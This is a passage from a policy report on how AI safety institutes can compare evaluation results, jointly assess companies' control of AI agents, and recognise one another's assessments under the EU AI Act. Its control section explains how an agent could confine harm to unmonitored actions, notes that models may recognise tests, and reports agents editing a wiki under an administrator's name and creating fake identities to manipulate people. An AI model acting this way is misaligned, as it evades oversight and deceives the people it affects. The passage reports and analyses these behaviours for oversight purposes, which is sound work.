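AISI still has 124 successes (62%) and Japan's institute 108 (54%). They got the same result on 176 tasks. Of the other 24, AISI alone succeeded on 20 and Japan's institute alone on 4, which accounts for the whole gap. The standard error of the difference is √(24 − 16²/200)/200, or 2.4 points. The 8-point gap divided by twice the standard error is about 1.7, so the institutes' results disagree. If their set-ups were equivalent, a split at least this uneven would occur less than twice in a thousand comparisons. The ordinary formula gave 0.81 for the same two scores, which would not have revealed the disagreement.

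The comparison also identifies 24 tasks whose transcripts the institutes can read. They may find, for instance, that Japan's time limit stopped the agent on most of the 20 it failed. They should repeat the tasks before drawing conclusions, because a model can succeed once and fail the next time with the same set-up. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) separates this variation between runs from the uncertainty in a paired difference. With ten attempts per task, the institutes would compare each task's success rates instead of single results.

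The results of a paired comparison apply only to the tasks in the test. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. On GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models NIST studied. Two institutes that drew different samples from this benchmark could get different scores just because one drew more chemistry questions.

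The institutes therefore need both calculations. They should use the same tasks and compare their results task by task to find out whether their laboratories work alike. When they tell a minister how good the model is at intrusion, they need the wider uncertainty, which new tasks would reduce more than further runs of the old ones.

### Validity: agreeing on the wrong thing

Two laboratories can get identical results from a test that doesn't measure the risk. Suppose both institutes find that the Californian model solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles. Each puzzle has a known solution, and nobody is defending the target. A real attacker has to choose a target, avoid detection and recover when something fails. The model might be much worse at this than at puzzles, or better if it has more time, and an E of zero would not show which.

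A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and *external validity* if its results hold outside the test. It has *internal validity* if its scores reflect the model's ability rather than a quirk of the test, such as a solution file left where the agent can find it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that existing benchmarks and audits are often weak on all three. The EU's Code of Practice requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, so a developer needs more than matching scores from two laboratories to comply with it.

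Trying to make results comparable can make tests less valid. Institutes find it easier to agree on how to mark questions with one right answer than on whether an attack plan would work. NAAIMES warns that automatic grading can push testers towards tasks that a machine can mark. A network of institutes that judged itself by how closely its scores matched would face the same temptation, and might drop the realistic tests first because they are the hardest to reproduce.

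Product tests have a similar problem. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people encounter a model through the applications built on it. Even if institutes agreed about the Californian model, they would still have to test the message sorter separately. Patients at two clinics may also write so differently that no single result applies to both clinics.

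Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. NAAIMES asks testers to report any sign of recognition in a model's written output and to discuss how it could have affected the results. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers cannot yet measure how often that happens. Comparing results between institutes does not solve the problem, because if AISI and Japan's institute use the same fictional company with the same implausible email addresses, the model can recognise the test and behave equally well in both laboratories. The institutes would be more likely to notice this if they disguised the test in different ways, but their scores would then be harder to compare.

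### Inspect as shared infrastructure

Shared software can match many of the test conditions that institutes would otherwise have to negotiate. In May 2024, AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* lists the software's ready-made parts, including prompts, tools, long conversations and grading by another model. A companion collection holds more than 200 evaluations. If AISI sends Japan's institute an Inspect test with its settings, the Japanese team can run the same code and get logs in the same format. UK AI Security Institute's *Best Practices for Evaluations* also calls for contributors to the collection to include a standard error with each score, which is needed for the E formula.

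More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's code, and METR built its own testing platform on it, according to *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The playbook, released in July 2026, covers the supporting infrastructure, such as secure places to run untrusted code and ways to audit calls to a model's provider. A new institute that used the playbook could save months of engineering, and AISI would find that institute's results easier to check.

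Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests advanced models, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. Apollo's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists disadvantages of the switch, including less control over design. Its old program also put more emphasis on type safety, which catches certain programming errors before a test runs. Apollo switched anyway because Inspect had features that would have taken it months to build. Most small institutes would probably make the same choice, and would then depend on decisions by AISI and Inspect's other contributors.

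The E score cannot detect a fault in shared software, because subtracting one score from the other mostly cancels any error common to both. People noticed the 15-point gap in LLaMA 65B's scores because testers had used different programs. If everyone had used the program that gave 48.8, nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

Institutes could keep using shared software and still check it for faults. They could run most tasks in Inspect and repeat perhaps fifty of them in another program, such as Singapore's Moonshot, with the same model, prompts and limits. If the results differed, they would know that the software was responsible. Singapore and South Korea could not establish this in 2026 because they had changed several things at once. Institutes should also mark some answers by hand, since both programs may use the same faulty answer key.

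## Joint research on AI control

The methods for comparing laboratories only work if every laboratory can test the same thing. This is rarely possible with AI control, the measures meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it is not aligned with its developers' intentions. Two institutes can download the same open model, but most control measures exist only inside the company that uses them. Governments have worked together on control mainly by funding research. METR, an American non-profit, has published some of the most detailed outside assessments of companies' safeguards.

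### What a control claim covers

Suppose the Californian company lets copies of its model work as agents on the company's code, including the software that will train the next model. A capability test could show whether an agent can hide a flaw in that code. A control claim is that the company would prevent any such attempt, or notice and stop it in time. To check that claim, testers need to know which files and machines the agent can reach, who or what monitors its actions, and how quickly staff respond to an alert.

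Suppose also that the company monitors 90% of its agents' actions and flags 80% of the harmful actions it monitors. If harmful actions were spread evenly, the company would flag 72% of them (0.9 × 0.8). But an agent that could tell which actions were unmonitored could limit its harm to those and never trigger an alert. Testers therefore have to look for the worst gap in monitoring as well as measure the average detection rate, which usually means reading the company's code and settings.

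Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes two kinds of claims. Some concern the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the company's ability to limit the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned, through monitoring, closed test environments, code review and software that blocks risky actions. An outsider with ordinary access to a model can test some claims of the first kind but very few of the second. Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use, which is the hardest for outsiders to examine.

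An incident at OpenAI shows why a company's response matters too. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They made some edits under an administrator's name. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public. Testing the model's skills would not have shown how the company would handle such an incident.

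### The Alignment Project

AISI leads the Alignment Project, an international fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control. It started in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition that included Canada's institute, British research funders, philanthropic organisations, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's institute and others joined in February 2026, bringing the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total.

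The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 grant applications from researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and announced the first 60 awards in February. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and the average is about £450,000. Recipients can also get cloud computing and regular advice from AISI's researchers.

Canada's institute committed C$1 million through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. The Government of Canada (2025) put the largest grant at C$1.8 million, or £1 million. At that rate, Canada's share is about £560,000, or 2% of the fund. CIFAR pays C$165,000 per project for one year, with a possible second year (CIFAR, 2026). Four Canadian researchers received funding, according to Amii (2026), an AI institute in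 Alberta where two of them work. At least part of Canada's contribution has therefore gone to researchers in Canada. This is an easy way for governments to cooperate, because each can support a common programme and still spend its money at home.

Only some of the research is about control in the strict sense. AISI highlighted three projects in February. LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying rules and incentives for the alignment and control of AI, and a Stanford team wants to make the results of training more predictable. This work may lead to better safeguards, but none of the projects aims to test safeguards that developers already use.

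The coalition also has close ties to the people and companies it might want to scrutinise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all fund it. Yoshua Bengio, who founded LawZero, was on the advisory board named at the launch. Expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the full proposals, so he may have had no influence on LawZero's grant, but AISI did not explain in its announcement how it handled his ties to both the coalition and LawZero.

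AISI has so far reported awards but no research findings, which is reasonable less than ten months after the first grants. The fund's future is less certain. In February AISI said that applications for the next round would open in the summer, but it now says on its website that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it promises other academic grants. Britain and Canada did not mention the project when they renewed their partnership in October. There is still political interest, however. In announcing the renewal, the Cabinet Office noted that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, had signed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at the United Nations in September.

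### What the EU funds and requires

No EU body is among the Alignment Project's listed partners. The AI Office has bought expertise separately, through a 2025 tender worth about €9 million for technical help on AI safety, including loss of control. The tender is meant to give a regulator better tests, whereas the Alignment Project lets researchers propose their own questions. Germany has come closer to joint research with Britain. In a 2026 statement published by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, the two governments agreed to "align research priorities" but did not set up a fund.

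The EU's Code of Practice requires more of developers who sign it than any of these research programmes. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess in their most capable models, alongside cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories must decide in advance how much risk they will accept, examine the model's tendencies as well as its abilities, and explain to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. Their security measures must also address the risk that a model copies itself out of the company or sabotages the company's work.

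The code lets developers choose many of their safeguards, which is sensible while nobody knows which work best. But it applies to models for the EU market, so a developer could report thoroughly to the AI Office on the model it sells and say very little about a stronger one its staff use every day.

### METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic

Between 21 July and 11 August 2026, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the unusually deep access that OpenAI gave them. They could read its code, the monitors' settings and internal documents, and interview about a dozen researchers and engineers. The testers mainly wanted to know how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored, and whether an agent could disable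 or subvert the monitoring.

They found several weaknesses. OpenAI later said it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked the fixes, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026). An exercise like this is much better at disproving a claim than at proving one, because a single confirmed gap shows that monitoring is incomplete, and two people working for three weeks might miss something. The findings also date quickly, since they describe the system as it was on 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it, and METR published its account ten weeks after the testing ended.

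METR's October review of Anthropic covered a broader subject but relied on much narrower evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's argument about the risk of serious harm from misaligned models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers with only that document can find gaps in the company's reasoning, but they cannot check whether its monitoring works as described. Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before its October announcement of deeper access for evaluators, and they expected later reviews to have different terms.

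Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed only minor points after the company's comments.

METR can gather some of its own evidence about a model. For example, its review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 drew on its own measurements of the length of software tasks the model could complete (METR, 2026). But it has no comparable way to measure a company's safeguards from outside.

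Even with better access, evaluators may be unable to publish their evidence. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used extensive internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which relied on redacted evidence. It could also disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A foreign government can see from this that METR and Anthropic disagree, but does not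 have the evidence to judge who is right.

### Assessors inside the companies

Both companies have since offered outsiders longer access. On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with a pilot for staff from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for a secure on-site workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

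OpenAI's pilot gives less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This seriously limits an assessment of control, because ordinary employees are likely to know which alerts their colleagues ignore. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that no standards yet existed for such work.

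The White House has also encouraged outside audits. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Because the hiring deadline is a month before the standards deadline, auditors may start work before there are any standards to audit against. None of the published deadlines involves a foreign government.

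### Arguments for a joint government programme

Governments could form a shared team to assess control inside companies, and the shortage of experts is a strong reason to do so. METR is on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's lists of evaluators. Earlier in 2026 it also ran a pilot on the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Norway could hardly recruit a comparable team on its own, and no developer would let ten national teams read its code. A shared team that visited several companies could also notice when one lacked a safeguard the others considered basic.

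Countries also share the risk, because an agent that escapes a company's control can cause damage wherever it has a network connection, as users of the German-language wiki found. Countries exposed to that damage have a reasonable claim to know how well the developer monitors its agents, even if they have no AI industry. Public employees could also easily meet one of Anthropic's conditions for evaluators, that they hold no shares in the company they assess.

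### Security, methods and consent

A detailed account of the weaknesses in a company's monitoring would be useful to an attacker, and perhaps to a later model if it entered the training data. Every government that held a copy would be another target for theft. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own that year, the theft of a key for using public models and an unsuccessful attempt to reach internal data. It believes that no sensitive information was lost but considered both to be near-misses. AISI has had a different kind of failure, in which, according to Moody, agents created fake human identities during AISI's own security testing and used them to try to manipulate people. A developer might reasonably ask what AISI had changed before giving AISI staff access.

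A joint team could reduce the danger by keeping its detailed findings on the developer's premises and telling partner governments only how serious the findings were. Those governments would then have to rely on the team's judgement, so the quality of its methods would matter. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of verification and auditing is premature. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. A model may score well on an alignment test only because its training taught it to pass such tests.

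Cotra's criticism is a good reason not to issue certificates or set a pass mark yet. It is a weaker reason to delay joint assessments, because METR found real faults at OpenAI without any agreed standard, and a team that assessed several companies would learn which methods find faults most often. But other researchers can improve those methods only if they can see the evidence, and the security objection applies most strongly to publishing that evidence. The team could publish its methods and keep the details of unfixed weaknesses secret, although the two are sometimes hard to separate.

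The need for developers' consent is harder to overcome. A government team without legal powers would depend on the developer much as METR does, and companies that expected a bad result could decline to take part. The AI Office can compel some access, but mainly to models on the EU market. Governments acting together could at least insist on common terms, such as the right to brief their own ministers, to interview staff without prior approval, to disclose when a company has redacted something, and to return to check that problems have been fixed. A developer would find it more awkward to refuse all ten members of the Network than to refuse Norway alone.

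Institutes can do some of this work without any company's permission. Two institutes could run an open model as an agent in a mock software firm, apply the same safeguards and check whether their teams find the same weaknesses. This would show them how reliable their methods are and let them train new staff without exposing anyone's secrets. They would still need access to a real developer to find out how well it controls its own agents.

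## Legal recognition of another country's AI assessments

A government does not have to act on another country's test results, however closely the two countries' laboratories agree. Legal recognition would change that by making an assessment from one country count in law in another. The EU's AI Act allows such recognition only for the certificates that some high-risk products need before they go on sale. The EU does not appear to have used this option yet, and the option would not cover tests of frontier models.

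### Four kinds of recognition

"Mutual recognition" can mean at least four things, which differ in how much a government leaves to others. Suppose the firm in Leeds wants to sell its message sorter to Japanese clinics, and Japan passes a law requiring approval for such products.

Japan could accept British *test data*. A Japanese assessor would read the British laboratory's report instead of repeating the tests, and would decide whether the sorter met Japanese rules. The two countries would have to agree on a test method and on the records a laboratory must keep. The firm would save the cost of repeated tests but would still need Japanese approval. According to the OECD, the EU has a similar agreement with Israel on good laboratory practice. The saving might be small for the sorter, because its error rate on English messages is a poor guide to its error rate on Japanese ones.

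Japan could accept British *accreditation*, relying on UKAS's finding that a laboratory is competent instead of sending its own inspectors. This requires the two countries' accreditation bodies to check each other's work. The laboratory avoids a second inspection, but this doesn't bring approval of the sorter any closer, since a competent laboratory may well find it unsafe.

Japan could let a British body assess the sorter against Japanese rules. Mutual recognition agreements usually work this way. The European Commission says these agreements set the conditions under which each side accepts the other's test results and certificates as proof of compliance with its own requirements. The British body would have to learn Japanese law, and Japan would want a say in which bodies qualify. The firm could use one assessor for both markets, but its product would still have to meet both sets of rules.

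Finally, Japan could decide that British rules are *equivalent* to its own, so that a sorter that complied with British law could go on sale in Japan. This would save the firm the most, because it would have only one set of rules to follow. Japan would need to trust British enforcement as well as the text of British law, and it would need a way to withdraw its decision if Britain weakened the rules. Japan would currently have little to compare with its own rules, because Britain has no general law on AI products.

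Equivalence takes time to establish even between laws from the same legislature. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Commission now has until August 2027 to specify where older EU product laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, so that companies need not meet both sets of requirements. Comparing EU law with foreign law would be harder, because the Commission does not control how another country enforces or changes its rules.

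Most evidence on how much mutual recognition saves companies comes from trade in ordinary goods. *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?*, from the Brussels think tank ECIPE, cites a survey of more than 8,000 EU exporters, who reported over 2,300 problems with conformity assessment. More than 90% of these problems were at least partly procedural, and using an assessor in the exporter's own country can remove much of that procedure. AI companies may gain less, because their main expense is probably documenting data, managing risks and arranging human oversight, which they have to do whoever assesses them.

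### Article 39 and its conditions

The AI Act sets its strictest product rules for "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment, education and biometric identification. Annex I lists existing EU product laws. An AI system generally counts as high-risk under Annex I if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as a lift or a medical device.

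Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Providers can often do this themselves. In other cases they need a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU member state has designated to carry out these assessments.

A notified body must normally be established under the law of a member state. Under the exception reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 39*, bodies in countries that have concluded an agreement with the EU "may be authorised to carry out the activities of notified bodies". They must either meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which include independence, competent staff and confidentiality, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". The second option lets negotiators accept a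 body that is organised differently but does the job equally well.

A Swiss or Canadian assessment body would still have to check a system against the AI Act, so a certificate of compliance with its own country's law would not be enough. Even with the agreement in place, each body needs authorisation.

The EU's legislators wanted the Commission to use this option. According to the European Commission's *Recital 127*, part of the Act's preamble, the Commission should "actively explore possible international instruments", particularly mutual recognition agreements. But a recital creates no duty by itself, and this one has no deadline. The July amendment left Article 39 unchanged.

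### Whether any agreement covers AI

The EU has mutual recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States, but none appears to cover the AI Act. They apply only to named sectors, such as machinery, electrical products and telecommunications equipment, and most are much older than the Act.

The clearest evidence comes from Switzerland, whose agreement with the EU is unusually broad. The two sides treat their technical rules as equivalent in many sectors, so a Swiss body can assess a product under Swiss rules for sale in the EU. But the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025) states that the agreement does not cover the AI Act's requirements, which affect 12 of its 20 product sectors. If a Swiss company used AI as a safety component in a lift, a Swiss body could still assess the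 lift, but the office expected that a body in the EU would have to assess the AI. The company would also have to appoint a representative in the EU for the AI aspects. Switzerland Global Enterprise, the country's export promotion agency, gave a similar warning in *Between a rock and a hard place* (August 2026).

The July amendment may reduce this burden. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow official standards. The European Union confirmed that these manufacturers keep that option when they add AI, provided they also follow standards or official specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

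The amendment also took machinery out of the Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. The Swiss agreement already has a machinery chapter, so it could eventually cover those requirements without mentioning the AI Act. Both sides would first have to update the chapter, but according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026), the EU has refused to update the agreement since May 2021 because of a wider dispute over institutions.

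On 2 March 2026, the EU and Switzerland signed a package of agreements meant to end the dispute. It will take effect only after both sides complete their own procedures, according to *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026) by MedTech Europe, the medical technology trade association. The Council of the European Union's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement* (2026) limits recognition to the laws listed in an annex, and its changes to that annex concern products such as gas appliances and measuring instruments, not AI.

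However, the protocol would let a joint committee add a chapter on AI by consensus, without a new treaty. Either side could then propose an assessment body, which would gain recognition unless the other side objected within 60 days. Switzerland would also need rules that achieve the same result as the EU's. It has no general AI law, and the Federal Office of Communications found that Swiss businesses were generally critical of adopting the AI Act in full.

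Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein may not need a recognition agreement, because they adopt much of the EU's market law through the European Economic Area. The AI Act was still under scrutiny for adoption there in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Turkey has agreed to adopt the EU's technical regulations as part of a customs union, according to *Mutual recognition with EEA EFTA states and Turkey*, a page from SECO, the Swiss economics ministry.

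The countries with the broadest access to the EU market have accepted much of EU product law. Japan has kept its own rules, but its agreement with the EU covers only a few sectors. A country that wants wide recognition for its AI assessments will probably have to follow much of the AI Act.

### Three products from one company

If the EU and Switzerland added AI to their agreement, it would make a real difference to only one of the three AI products that a hypothetical Zurich company sells in the EU.

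| Product | Who assesses it under the AI Act | Rules apply from | What recognition would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment tool | The company | 2 December 2027 | Fewer formalities at most |
| Biometric identification system | The company, if it fully applies official standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 | A choice of assessors in Switzerland |
| Frontier general-purpose model | Nobody carries out a conformity assessment; the AI Office supervises | 2 August 2025 | Nothing |

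The recruitment tool ranks job applicants, which makes it high-risk under Annex III. Under Article 43(2) of the Act, companies assess such tools themselves. The company checks its own quality management and technical documents, signs a declaration that the tool complies, and adds the EU's CE mark. No notified body takes part, so there is no foreign certificate to recognise. An agreement might spare the company from appointing a representative in the EU, as the existing agreement does for Swiss makers of machine tools.

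The company can already reuse foreign tests of the recruitment tool without a treaty. New York City, for example, requires a bias audit of certain hiring tools within the year before their use. The company could include this audit as evidence in its EU file, but it would have to show that results for New York applicants are relevant to applicants in Europe.

The biometric system identifies people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Biometric systems are the only Annex III systems for which the Act may require a notified body. Under Article 43(1), the company may assess the system itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards (European standards with a special legal status) or common specifications (rules the Commission can adopt when standards are missing). Otherwise, a notified body must examine the company's quality management and technical documents, and can run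 its own tests.

If the standards are still missing in December 2027, and the Commission has not adopted specifications instead, the company will need a notified body. Under Article 39, the company could use one in Zurich. This would be convenient, but the company would not avoid a second assessment, because Switzerland currently has no procedure equivalent to the AI Act's.

An agreement might not cover every sale of the biometric system. When the police or immigration authorities are the intended users, the Act gives the notified body's role to a public supervisory authority, so a private assessor in Zurich could not do the assessment. If the company built the system on its own general-purpose model, the July amendment makes the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment, and the Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies "designated in accordance with this Regulation". It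 is unclear whether a foreign body authorised under Article 39 counts as designated, so the EU and Switzerland should ideally settle this in their agreement.

The frontier model comes under a separate chapter of the Act. The company must document the model and, if it poses systemic risk, evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But the Act does not require a conformity assessment or a certificate for a general-purpose model, so notified bodies have no role, and neither do foreign bodies under Article 39. Only the Commission can enforce the rules for these models, and it can demand documents or test a model under Articles 91 and 92.

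A British or American institute's test of the frontier model therefore has no special legal status in the EU, however thorough it is. Even without a recognition agreement, the AI Office can consider the results as evidence, and the company can cite them when explaining why the model is safe enough. The results could hardly have much more legal weight than that, since the EU states in the July amendment that even its own codes of practice do not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

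The EU could negotiate a treaty on frontier testing, outside Article 39. The parties would first have to decide what to recognise, because AISI and its foreign counterparts report findings but do not certify models as safe. If the treaty made foreign findings binding on the AI Office, the EU would probably also have to amend the Act, which leaves compliance decisions to the Commission.

### Late standards and new dates

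Even for biometric systems, negotiators would struggle to complete an agreement now, because the technical requirements are unsettled. For instance, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which two assessors could interpret differently. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to turn such phrases into criteria an assessor can check. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement.

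In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations made up of national standards bodies, for AI standards. The EU postponed the high-risk rules because of delays to the standards and to the appointment of national authorities. The July amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Act will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

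Outsiders have had difficulty following the work on the standards. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the organisations develop them. Foreign governments also have an interest in this, because their assessment bodies would have to apply the standards. Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey can already take part through their standards bodies, which are members of CEN and CENELEC, but those of Canada, Japan and the United States are not members.

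Fewer companies may need certificates in the first years than the new dates suggest. If the Zurich company lawfully starts selling its biometric system before 2 December 2027, it can generally keep selling it without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Companies often update AI products, so the exemption may not last long, though a company could delay an improvement to keep it.

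Notified bodies are at an early stage as well. DEKRA, a German testing company, announced in *Standards for Trustworthy and Compliant AI* that the Dutch Accreditation Council had accredited it to assess biometric systems under the Act. Biometric Update's *DEKRA to conduct conformity assessment on high risk biometric systems* reported the company's claim to be the first officially authorised organisation. But accreditation shows only that DEKRA is competent. A member state must also designate it and notify the Commission, using a list of codes that the EU did not adopt until July.

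Bodies that already assess products such as lifts and toys may also assess the AI in those products if authorities have checked their independence and competence. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The postponement gives negotiators more time but leaves them with no completed assessments to judge. The preamble to the EU's agreement with the United States, the *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, states that recognition requires "confidence in the continued reliability of the other Party's conformity assessments", and neither side can have much confidence before any assessments have been carried out. The EU could start with a trial period in which a foreign body and an EU notified body assess the same biometric system and compare their conclusions.

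### Accreditation networks and ISO/IEC 42001

Accreditation already works across borders. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on conformity assessment, describes a hierarchy of international standards. Accreditation bodies such as UKAS work under ISO/IEC 17011. They accredit testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025 and product certifiers against ISO/IEC 17065, which the report identifies as the preferred standard for outside assessment of high-risk AI. The report also describes reciprocal agreements under which accreditation bodies check one another's work and accept one another's accreditations. EA, a European network of accreditation bodies, runs such agreements, as do two worldwide organisations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers.

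The members of these agreements are accreditation bodies, not governments, so a regulator outside the EU can still refuse a foreign certificate unless its own law or a treaty requires it to accept one. CEN-CENELEC therefore overstate the agreements' effect when they call them binding under international law.

Accreditation would also be of limited use for frontier tests at present. A laboratory usually gets ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for particular kinds of test, and an outside expert has to be able to judge whether it does them properly. AISI changes its tests as models improve, and experts still disagree about many of the methods. An institute could more easily get accreditation for routine work, such as running a fixed benchmark and calculating the margin of error in the results.

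The management standard ISO/IEC 42001 has the same text in every country, which could make recognition easier, but a company certified against it might not meet the AI Act's rules on quality management. The standard gives companies considerable freedom to set their own objectives, while the Act requires quality management that protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of the people their products affect. The European standards organisations are therefore writing a separate standard for quality management under the Act.

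### Mappings between national frameworks

Governments have also compared their voluntary frameworks line by line. In 2023 NIST and Singapore published a "crosswalk" between NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify, Singapore's framework for testing AI. In 2024 Japan's institute and NIST compared NIST's framework with Japan's guidelines for business. These documents match parts of one framework to parts of the other, so a company that has followed one can see what it still has to do for the other.

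A mapping saves the company some paperwork but gives it no right to sell anything, and it can make two frameworks look more alike than they are. Both might require accuracy tests before release. The firm in Leeds might need 50 patient messages to satisfy one and several thousand to satisfy the other, yet the mapping would show a match. Before treating such frameworks as equivalent, governments would have to compare how much evidence each requires, what result counts as a pass, and what happens to a company that fails.

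## How mutual recognition has worked in other industries

The EU does not appear to have used the AI Act's option to recognise foreign assessors, but governments have accepted one another's assessments of firewalls, medical devices, aircraft and medicines for years. These older schemes are the best evidence of what mutual recognition requires and how it fails. Their operators publish good figures on how much the schemes are used, but very few on savings.

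| Scheme | Members | What they accept from each other | Time to operation | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | 36 participants by August 2025 | Security certificates for IT products | Two years from the decision to narrow recognition to the revised arrangement (2012–2014) | 382 certificates in 2024 |
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, US | Audits of manufacturers | Three years from pilot to permanent programme | 6,459 sites in 2022 |
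| Aviation safety agreement | EU, US | Approvals and technical findings | Nearly three years from signature | Lower European fees for US products |
| 1998 agreement, medicines annex | EU, US | Factory inspections | 19 years from signature | All 28 EU member states by July 2019 |

### Common Criteria: certificates for IT security

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and operating systems. Under an arrangement dating from May 2000, some members issue certificates and all members recognise the results. The manufacturer lists its security claims for a product, an accredited laboratory tests the product against them, and a national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, points out that meeting the manufacturer's claims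 does not by itself make a product secure.

Under the Common Criteria arrangement, a manufacturer can use one evaluation in all the member countries. The arrangement has grown from 22 members in 2006 to 36, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. Checa's *Common Criteria Statistics 2024* counts 382 certificates in 2024, 88 fewer than in the record year of 2023.

The evaluations also improved products. American officials told GAO that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. But a manufacturer could instead remove a faulty feature from the evaluation and leave it unfixed. The American scheme had never measured its effectiveness, partly because laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with manufacturers.

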